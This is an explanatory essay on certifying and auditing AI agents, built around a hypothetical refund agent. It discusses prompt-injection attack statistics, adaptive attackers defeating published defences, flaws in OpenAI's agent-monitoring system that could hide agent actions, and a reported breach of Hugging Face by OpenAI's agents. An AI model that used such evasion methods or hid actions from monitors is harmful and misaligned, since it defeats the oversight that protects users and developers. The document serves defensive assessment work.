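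A low overall attack success rate can hide a type of attack that often works. Suppose testers make 2,000 attempts on the refund agent, 200 from each of ten attack families. Nine families never succeed, and the tenth succeeds half the time. The overall success rate is 100 out of 2,000, or 5 per cent, which may look tolerable, but a fraudster who discovers the tenth family will get his money on about half of his attempts.

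Suppliers share more detailed documents privately. In August, ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' published policies, recorded that the AI coding tool Cursor had added AIUC-1 to the certifications on its security page. Cursor offers the certificates and reports on request. AIUC says a good evidence package would include the test methods and conditions, acceptance criteria, limitations and results, but it accepts that boards, auditors and other readers need different amounts of detail.

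The standard itself discourages publication. It requires companies to keep records of adversarial test cases, methods and outcomes under restricted access, and to limit what they disclose about their systems, including performance metrics. Some of this is justified, because attackers could reuse the successful attacks in those records. A table showing the success rate for each family of attacks would reveal much less. It would still show a fraudster where to begin, so a supplier might reasonably fix the worst weakness before sharing the table with anyone outside.

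The shop can at least ask for the test evidence in confidence. Zeltser recommends requesting evidence from the most recent quarterly retest, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. To be useful for the refund agent, that evidence would need to cover each attack family separately and show how much money left the account when an attack worked. The shop could then judge the agent for itself and would have little further use for the certificate.

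## The case for publishing findings without a certificate

If the test evidence is more useful to the shop than the certificate, the supplier could publish the evidence and skip the certificate. The main argument for doing so is that a pass doesn't show how much the assessor saw or how sure they are. One assessor might have spent three days sending the refund agent hostile emails, and another three months with its configuration, its logs and the staff who approve large refunds. If both found that the agent met the criteria, their certificates would look the same.

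A certifier who can only pass or fail a company also has to leave out part of a mixed finding. The nonprofit METR reached such a finding in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined what Anthropic's August 2026 report said about the risks of automating AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

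Assessors can also report flaws without first confirming that the company has fixed them. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, and both nonprofits said publicly that they had not verified the fixes. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier who finds a serious failure must verify the correction before issuing a certificate, which is the same one a company without the failure would get.

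### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for such reports. Under this plan, every audit would end in a report that gives the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning, with a summarised or redacted version for outsiders. The plan doesn't reject certificates, but each one would lapse when its assumptions stop holding. Several authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would presumably get more work if the plan were widely adopted.

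In a frontier AI audit, as they define it, auditors verify the developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". "Frontier" means general-purpose AI that is no more than a year behind the best. The refund agent's supplier probably falls outside the definition because it builds on a rented model, but the developer of that model may well fall within it.

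Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the whole company because a correct finding about one part can mislead readers about the rest. They call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways to make it. Auditors may examine a well-behaved flagship product while the company's staff use an internal version with wider permissions. The settings around a model may change after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat does harm through a long chain of tool calls. And a company may protect its public service well but carelessly store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A thief could then run the model without the safeguards the auditors tested.

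Auditors therefore need to look at the company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models, which goes well beyond a management-system audit. They can use records of hardware use, for instance, to find a large training run that nobody mentioned.

Even a very favourable audit of the AI developer wouldn't answer the shop's question, because the auditors might never learn that the refund agent's €200 limit exists only in a prompt. The paper accepts that particular deployments need their own assessments.

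### The four AI Assurance Levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) expresses how much confidence an audit can support. The levels differ mainly in what auditors may see and what they have to take on trust. The API in the first row is the interface through which other programs use a model.

| Level | What auditors may see | What they take on trust | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
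| AAL-1, limited | One system through its API, in several versions, plus a few internal documents, for weeks or a few months | Most of what the company tells them | Achievable, with pilots completed |
| AAL-2, moderate | Key systems in more depth, samples of training logs, records of decisions, and staff from several departments, for months | That the samples are representative and the company isn't deceiving them | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
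| AAL-3, high | Any system, process or decision, including model internals and training data, over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this continuously, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat or break well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

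At the two lower levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors may catch mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to catch fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

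The paper's sample conclusions would show readers roughly what the auditors did. At AAL-1, auditors might report that three weeks of testing through an API produced no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, they might report that they reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rules for one deployment.

The paper estimates, very loosely, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two higher levels several million dollars a year. Nobody will spend that on an agent that pays out €200 at a time, so the shop would need a cheaper report from an ordinary assurance firm.

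The British government hoped to encourage third-party AI assurance firms. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, of which independent assessors made up a relatively small part. The roadmap defined assurance broadly, as ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate" trustworthiness, and a published report can do that as well as a certificate can. The government's website now labels the roadmap as a paper from the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026, so it is weak evidence of what the present government wants.

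### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI announced "embedded" assessors, outsiders who work inside the company. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public.

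Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

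Anthropic plans two lower tiers for other evaluators. Those in the middle tier would get less access but similar publication rights, and those in the lowest would need Anthropic's approval to publish anything. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. A reader told only that outsiders evaluated Anthropic wouldn't know that one of them needs permission to publish.

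OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and monitoring, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training and publish its findings, although its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

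Apollo's terms are the most detailed. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports on whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. The blogger thezvi quotes the conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

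In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access", and critics think these terms fall well short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't already approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. Its rival Anthropic made the same point about standards in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

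METR's access at Anthropic and Apollo's access at OpenAI come closer to AAL-2. Neither reaches AAL-3, at which auditors may examine any system, process or decision.

### A published report and its limits

METR had already spent about eleven weeks on a separate assessment of Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. It examined internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the results.

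According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's central estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to using AI, and called that number very uncertain too.

It also gave reasons why the estimate might be wrong. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the comparison. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more research tasks. METR found no major obstacle to continued progress over the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion and admitted that its understanding of possible obstacles had changed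 several times during the assessment.

The largest limit was that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that this evidence was redacted, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

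Readers therefore have to trust METR for a lot of the argument, much as they would a certifier. But they know how wide the estimate's range is and that most of the best evidence is missing, so they can discount the conclusion accordingly.

The short answer in the public version of Anthropic's August risk report served readers poorly because it left out the company's uncertainty. It described the speed-up of Anthropic's research from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a best estimate slightly under two and suspected that even this was too high, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

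### Whether a level can serve as the short answer

The shop's buyer may have one afternoon to compare six suppliers. A long report on each doesn't help a buyer who can't tell a serious limitation from a routine one. Brundage and colleagues partly concede this, since they expect shared audits to spare less expert buyers the work of evaluating frontier AI themselves. They also expect "audit credentials" to help companies win contracts, and a credential is useful to a busy buyer only if the buyer can rely on it instead of reading the report.

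Specialists also struggle with the underlying material. After OpenAI's agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent six days on site investigating. They had so much to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the output of the agents they used was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. A buyer who asks a chatbot to summarise an assessor's report may get a summary with the same faults.

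Readers can't always see the limits of published findings, either. In the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring system, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. CNA reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and that METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions. If the summary doesn't mention some part of the system, readers can't tell whether the assessors found nothing there or OpenAI removed what they found. Redactions are not always this damaging. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That assurance is useful only because METR was free to say if they had.

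An assurance level is shorter than any report, but it expresses the auditors' confidence, not what they found. Anyone who knows the scale can tell from "AAL-1" that the auditors took most of the company's statements on trust. But Brundage and colleagues note that auditors could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A company could truthfully advertise an AAL-3 audit that had gone badly, and many buyers would take the 3 for a good mark.

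Real assessments also fit the levels poorly. Apollo will have access to unreleased models and training data, which is more than AAL-1 requires, but it can't talk freely to staff. METR's staff at Anthropic have nearly an employee's access, but not to the models' architecture. Giving either assessment a single number would mean rounding up or down, and buyers would again not see what the assessors had missed. An assessor who chose its own number would be tempted to round up. The paper proposes an oversight body for auditors, which could discourage that.

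Printing the scope and main conclusion next to the level would keep the 3 from misleading readers, and would take only a few lines. If an independent assessor signed those lines to confirm that a named system had met specified criteria, they would be a certificate under ISO/IEC 17000, whatever the supplier called them.

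## What surviving some attacks shows about other attacks

Suppose the shop gets the test evidence for the refund agent. Testers sent the agent 5,000 hostile emails, 500 from each of ten attack families, and none produced a refund that the agent should have refused. The supplier wants to advertise the agent as "robust against attack", but the testers would rather write that it withstood these ten families when used by an attacker who can send emails but can't read the agent's instructions.

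The supplier can reasonably argue that every test covers only a sample, and that people rely on samples all the time. For example, a carmaker crashes a few cars into a few barriers, and nobody expects it to test every possible collision. If 5,000 attempts of ten different kinds all failed, the model has presumably learned something general in training about ignoring instructions in emails, which should also help against an eleventh kind.

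A fraudster looks for the weakest part of an AI agent, whereas nobody running a crash test moves the wall around to find the weakest part of the car. The fraudster needs only one method that works. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) expresses this as an inequality. For each family of attacks, take the share of scenarios in which the agent survives the best attacker who uses only that family. The agent's real strength is the lowest of these shares. Testers who try only some families find the lowest share among those, which can't be lower than the lowest share overall and will be higher if they left out the family with the lowest share. An incomplete test can therefore overstate the agent's strength.

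The word "robust" adds to the confusion. ISO/IEC (2025), in a draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks, define robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". Their rule for passing a test is narrower. The assessor picks one property, such as giving the same answer when the input contains typing errors, and sets a failure-rate threshold in advance. A system that stays below the threshold counts as robust "along that property". The supplier could use this rule to call its agent robust to misspelt refund requests, but not to call it robust without qualification.

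In EU law, "robustness" may not cover deliberate attacks. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain that the Act's Article 15 uses the word for resilience to accidental errors and faults, and puts attacks under "cybersecurity". The Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of both, but leaves it to technical standards to specify that level.

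### What 5,000 failed attempts show

Let p be the chance that a single hostile email succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 5,000 fail is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a p of about 0.0006, or 0.06 per cent. More generally, the bound after n failures and no successes is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

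Even a 0.06 per cent success rate matters when sending emails costs almost nothing. An attacker who sends 1,000 of them, each with an independent 0.06 per cent chance, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0006)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 45 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show whether it is. To put an upper limit of 1 per cent on the attacker's chance over 1,000 emails, the testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a success.

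The 0.06 per cent is also an average over ten families, so the success rate for one family could be higher. The testers made only 500 attempts with each, so the bound for any single family is 3/500, or 0.6 per cent. At that rate, a fraudster who finds that family would need 100 emails instead of 1,000 for the same 45 per cent chance.

The test gives no bound on how often an untested eleventh family of attacks would work. The 5,000 failures would have been just as likely if that family always worked as if it never did, so sending another 50,000 emails from the first ten families wouldn't help. The supplier may have good reasons to expect the eleventh family to fail, but those reasons have to come from knowledge of how the agent works and how attacks on it resemble each other.

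### Why an adaptive attacker breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that every hostile email has the same chance of success. But an attacker who reads the agent's replies and rewrites his email can learn from each failure, so his 200th attempt may be much more likely to succeed than his first.

*BrowseSafe++* reports a 0.49 per cent success rate for fixed injections against GPT-5.5. At that rate, 64 independent attempts per task would have succeeded at least once on about 27 per cent of tasks, but an attacker who could revise his attempts succeeded on 65 per cent.

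Kurakin and colleagues measured the effect of learning more directly. They had one Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, attack another, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 100 scenarios with 150 attempts at each. The target held out in 35 per cent of the scenarios when the attacker had no record of what had worked in earlier ones, but in only 5 per cent when the attacker could save successful strategies and reuse them. The models and the number of attempts were the same in both cases.

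Their main experiment comes close to a real version of the refund calculation. This time the target was Gemini 4 Argon. Three weaker Gemini models attacked it in the same 100 scenarios, and each failed in all of them within 150 attempts, for a total of 15,000 failures per attacker. The 3/n shortcut gives a bound of 0.02 per cent per attempt, so an attacker with 150 attempts should succeed in no more than about 3 per cent of scenarios. When the researchers used Gemini 4 Argon itself as the attacker, it succeeded in 13 per cent of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 per cent within the full 320.

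The 3 per cent bound was a fair estimate for the weaker attackers, the best of whom succeeded in just under 1 per cent of scenarios in a separate analysis in the same paper. It didn't apply to a stronger attacker, who wrote different emails with different chances of success, and a reader couldn't have foreseen him from the 15,000 failures.

Testers who adapt their attacks get a more realistic result but fewer independent observations. If they send 5,000 emails as ten searches of 500, with each email in a search building on the last, they have closer to ten observations than 5,000. If all ten searches fail, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance that the next similar search succeeds is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 per cent. The bound after 5,000 independent emails fail is 0.06 per cent, even though that test is easier to pass. A buyer who compares two suppliers by this number alone could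 pick the one with the easier test.

### What adaptive attackers have achieved

In an early example, CAISI tested an agent running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The model resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for it, using a random subset of the tasks in a simulated office, and tested them on the remaining tasks. The most effective existing attack had succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and a certificate issued before the new attacks could have accurately reported that figure. The most effective new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings that they weren't designed for, including a bank.

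*The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested twelve published defences. The developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate exceeded 90 per cent against most of them. It rose from about 1 per cent to over 95 per cent against two defences that rely on wording or marking the prompt more carefully, and from 2 per cent to 96 per cent against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. The most effective filter still let 71 per cent of the attacks through.

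The attackers in that study had advantages that an ordinary fraudster lacks. They had no tight limit on computing power, and when they attacked filters, they could see how confident the filter was that a text was malicious. The shop's fraudster would see only the agent's reply. The study's 90 per cent success rate therefore does not predict the shop's losses, but it does show that the near-zero figures depended heavily on which attacks the developers had chosen to try.

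An attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows about the defence. One defence, MELON, runs the agent twice and compares its actions. The attack succeeded against MELON 76 per cent of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95 per cent of the time when the attacker did. A supplier that publishes the design of its defence should therefore rely on tests in which the attacker knows that design.

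The study also compared software with people, through an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. Testers who used only the software would have reported nearly a third of these cases as safe. The researchers conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust and can at best show that someone tried as hard as possible to break it and failed.

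*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, larger competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attempt succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply to the user showed no sign of it. Participants succeeded against every model, at rates per attempt ranging from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both.

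The 0.5 per cent figure is less reassuring because participants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. For every model, successes also kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts. The attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas, so a tester would have had no natural point at which to call the search complete. These attackers, too, had an easier task than real ones, because they could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause.

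Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026 the attacks from that competition had mostly stopped working against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, succeeding less than 1 per cent of the time. In the same paper's new scenarios, the strongest attacker beat Gemini 4 Argon in 34 out of 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 90, and each of three open-weight models (which anyone can download) in 99. A certifier who had only replayed the competition's attacks would have had good grounds to consider the problem almost solved.

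This experiment is hard to apply to the refund agent for two reasons. Google had switched off the protections that normally surround its models, and the attacker's goal was a harmless but irrelevant action, such as logging someone's blood pressure while the agent was booking a tutoring session. The researchers chose such goals because a model that mistakes the attacker's text for a real instruction might still refuse an action that looks dangerous. Such a refusal would help protect the shop, but a €190 refund is an ordinary action for a refund agent, so it may not look suspicious.

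The researchers also ran a smaller comparison against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's outer protections on. The one public adaptive attack tool they could get running broke 2 of 80 scenarios. A version of their own attacker broke 6, with only 25 attempts per scenario. Both rates are low, but a supplier who used the public tool would have reported a third as many successful attacks.

### When resistance carries over

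The supplier's argument has some basis, because a system's success against some attacks is some evidence of how it will do against others. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the model. None of the rerun attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5.

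Attacks therefore differ in difficulty, and a system that survives the hard ones will probably survive many of the easy ones. If the refund agent's testers had used attacks that break the most resistant models available, their clean result would be much stronger evidence of security than the same result with old jailbreaks copied from the internet. It still wouldn't show that the agent could survive even harder attacks.

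Comparisons between models also stay fairly consistent across attacks. In the experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon resisted best whichever model attacked it, and the open-weight models resisted worst. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends using such results to help buyers compare the risks of different models. So the supplier could say with some confidence that its new version resisted attack better than its old one under the same test. But rankings can depend on the setting. Across all models, the competition's participants succeeded more often against agents that call tools (4.8 per cent) than against agents that operate a computer screen (3.1 per cent), but for Gemini 2.5 Pro the order was reversed (8.9 and 16.2 per cent).

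Even an adaptive test can miss the most effective family of attacks. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google result for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When an adaptive attacker could choose any method, the model survived in 60 per cent of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker had to use one particular family, it survived in only 36 per cent. The attacker with a free choice should have done at least as well, since that family was also available, but in practice used the attempts on other methods.

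One reason is that attackers who are rewarded for success tend to repeat whatever worked last time. Damianakis and Psounis compared several automated attackers on a set of simulated agent tasks, with the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B as the target, and sorted the successful attacks into 34 techniques. The most successful attacker, which its developers had trained beforehand, succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios, with 21 techniques. The researchers' own tool, which works through a long list of techniques, succeeded in only 43 per cent, but with 31 techniques. Six techniques worked only for their tool, and three only for the other attackers.

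Their tool has an advantage here because it searches the same list they used for counting. But the comparison does show that a high success rate doesn't imply broad coverage. If the shop has two test reports on the same agent, the one with more successful attacks may cover fewer families.

Repairing an agent after a test can make it slightly more vulnerable to other attacks. In an experiment that Damianakis and Psounis cite, developers added attacks built on two templates to a model's safety training. The success rate of another family of attacks, which they had left out of the training, rose from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent. A supplier who trains the refund agent on the emails that fooled it, and then passes a retest with similar emails, could therefore get a better report even though the agent has become weaker overall. Broader training seems to help. Damianakis and Psounis also cite evidence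 that models resist unseen jailbreaks better when their training covers a wider range of attack skills, even with the same number of examples.

A test's result also depends on who takes part. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attack texts that worked across several models and scenarios. Texts from the largest group succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Four of the five groups each came entirely from one participant, a different person for each group. If a few of the 464 entrants had been absent, the competition might have missed some of its most widely useful attacks. The firm testing the refund agent may have assigned three people to it. A published list of attack types would help them find gaps in their plan, but it can't include methods nobody has thought of yet.

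### Mathematical certificates

Some claims about attacks cover methods that nobody has thought of, because they rest on a proof. ISO/IEC says that formal methods can be "sound", meaning they give guarantees, while statistical tests are not sound but can find counterexamples. Researchers call these proven claims "certified robustness". The certificate here is a mathematical statement about one input, and no third party needs to sign it.

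Randomized smoothing is among the most widely applicable of these methods. Suppose the shop asks customers for a photograph of the damaged item, and a classifier labels each picture "damaged" or "undamaged". A fraudster might alter a few pixels so that the classifier labels an undamaged item "damaged". To protect against this, the shop makes many copies of each picture, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the classifier on all of them, and uses the most common label.

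If one answer wins by a large margin, a small change to the original picture can't overturn it. The guarantee holds for any change smaller than a radius r:

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer, and pB is an upper bound on the share that get the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −2.33, so r is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

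The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. No attack that changes the image by less than 1.16 can change the answer, even if the attack is new or the attacker has spent a long time adapting it. No number of failed attacks can support a claim like this. The only statistical doubt comes from estimating pA and pB from a finite number of noisy copies, and the shop can reduce that doubt by making more copies.

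The guarantee is narrow, however. Turning one pixel of a colour photograph from black to white changes three values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or about 1.73. That change is already outside the guarantee. It may well not fool the classifier, but the proof doesn't rule out that it could.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) show in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that the guarantee leaves out much else. Most importantly, it doesn't cover whether the answer is right. Suppose the classifier mistakes an intact vase for a damaged one and gives that answer for 99 per cent of the noisy copies. The mistake gets the same radius of 1.16 as a correct answer would, so the certificate guarantees that small changes to the picture won't correct it. The fraudster may also have altered the picture before the shop received it, in which case the certificate applies to the altered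 version.

Their simplest example is a classifier that ignores its input and gives the same answer 75 per cent of the time. With two possible answers and σ = 0.5, the formula gives every picture a radius of about 0.34. The classifier has learned nothing, but a supplier could truthfully say that it had certified 100 per cent of the classifier's answers.

The guarantee also depends on how one measures a change. Rotating a photograph slightly may alter thousands of pixel values by a large amount, so the usual certificates are unlikely to cover it, although a person would hardly notice. Cullen and colleagues also prove that a guarantee shrinks when the attacker's changes are measured differently. If the attacker may change every pixel value by up to some fixed amount, their formula divides the radius by the square root of the number of values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528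 values, so the radius of 1.16 covers changes of only about 0.003 per value, less than one step of brightness in an ordinary image file.

Certificates can help an attacker who sees them, because they show which nearby changes are certain to fail. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing them only to people with trusted access. They accept that a partial guarantee can improve security, but worry that buyers will hear "guaranteed" and neglect other protections.

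A radius would be of little use for the refund agent's emails, because an attacker can write anything in an email. He has no original to stay close to, as he would if he were altering a photograph and wanted people to accept it. Researchers have begun to certify some text classifiers against a limited number of edits, but a prompt injection can be several sentences long.

Still, the form of the claim is worth copying because, unlike "robust against attack", it has to specify what the attacker may change, by how much, and which result stays the same.

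### Evidence for a broader claim

A claim about the refund agent can cover every family of attack if it depends on something that no email can influence. *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* explains that no detector catches every injection, so Google uses fixed rules outside the model to restrict which web addresses the agent can open or send information to. Even if an attacker persuades the model to send a customer's data to the attacker's website, the rules can still block the connection.

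The €200 limit works the same way if the payment service enforces it. Testers can check the limit without fooling the model, by assuming that an attacker already controls it and sending requests straight to the payment service in its place. They would try €201 and €5,000, the same refund twice in one second, and an amount in another currency. They would also read the configuration to check that the agent has no other way to move money and can't change the limit itself.

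If all of this goes well, the supplier can claim that no email can make the agent pay out more than €200 in one refund without approval. This includes emails from attack families that nobody has invented yet, because it doesn't matter what led the model to make the request. The claim still depends on the payment service, its passwords and the staff who approve larger refunds, who are probably the weakest point. If they see only the agent's own summary of a case, an attacker who controls the agent can mislead them too, so the approval screen should take the order and the amount directly from the database.

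A cap on the total would limit losses from repeated small refunds. If the payment service stops all automatic refunds once they reach €2,000 in a day, the shop can lose at most €2,000 a day from them, whatever the attack success rate. That limit is more useful to the shop than the 0.06 per cent figure. The drawback is that honest customers will have to wait for refunds on days when the cap takes effect. Dziemian and colleagues and Kurakin and colleagues both conclude from their results that developers shouldn't rely only on training the model.

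Some decisions don't allow such a control. If a customer writes that a €60 lamp arrived broken, somebody has to judge whether to believe her, and no rule in the payment service can do that. For decisions like this the supplier has only tests, but it can design them to give more evidence about untested attack families.

A testing firm could check whether an agent's resistance carries over to unfamiliar attacks by holding back whole attack families, much as CAISI tried its new attacks on tasks that it hadn't used to develop them. The supplier would finish its defence first, and independent testers who know the design would then invent families that the supplier has never seen. If the agent resisted these about as well as the familiar ones, and did so again in later rounds, that would be real evidence that its resistance carries over.

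Testers would need many attack families to make the evidence strong. If ten new families all fail, the upper bound on the chance that the next one succeeds is about 26 per cent, the same as after ten failed searches. For the bound to fall below 5 per cent, all of 59 new families would have to fail. These bounds assume that the next family resembles a random draw from the same source, and a determined attacker will look for one that doesn't.

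The testers should also report how success grows with effort. The strongest attacker's success against Gemini 4 Argon more than doubled between 150 and 320 attempts, so it might have kept rising with more attempts. If people and software had both made thousands more attempts and found nothing new, a reader could be more confident, at least about attackers of similar skill.

The claim also has to state how skilled the attacker was. Kurakin and colleagues found that models with higher scores on a separate hacking benchmark were generally more successful attackers. Gemini 4 Argon scored 87 per cent on that benchmark and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 22 per cent. The claim "withstood 150 adaptive attempts per scenario" would have been true of Gemini 4 Argon in all 100 scenarios when the weaker model attacked, but in 87 when the stronger one did. If software carried out the attacks on the refund agent,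 the shop should ask which model the software used.

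## Whether a result holds for other configurations and later dates

Suppose the testers used the strongest attacker they could find, and the refund agent resisted it. They tested one set-up of the agent over a few days in March. By the time the shop's buyer reads the report, the supplier may have added a tool, the AI developer may have replaced the model, and somebody may have invented a new attack. The buyer needs to know which of these changes would invalidate the result.

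### The same model in different set-ups

In this hypothetical case, one hostile email in a hundred gets the agent's language model to follow the attacker's instructions, whatever else the supplier connects to the model. The table adds one capability at a time and gives an example of the harm such an email could then do.

| What the agent has | What a successful email could do |
|---|---|
| Only the shop's returns policy | Produce a wrong answer |
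| Also access to all orders | Reveal other customers' names and addresses |
| Also a refund tool that pays only the card on the order | Get the attacker his money back for goods he keeps |
| Also a tool that changes the card on an order | Send other customers' refunds to the attacker |
| Also delivery companies' notes | Let someone who has never emailed the shop do any of this |
| Also a memory of earlier conversations | Change how the agent treats later customers |

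The refund tool by itself can only return money to whoever paid, and the card tool by itself moves no money. A tester who examined each tool separately could reasonably pass both, but an attacker who can use them together can steal from other customers.

A change in permissions can matter just as much. With a limit of €200, an attacker who sends 1,000 emails and succeeds with ten of them gets at most €2,000. If the shop raises the limit to €2,000, the same ten successes can cost it €20,000. The attack success rate is 1 per cent in both cases, so a report that gives only this rate would not show the difference.

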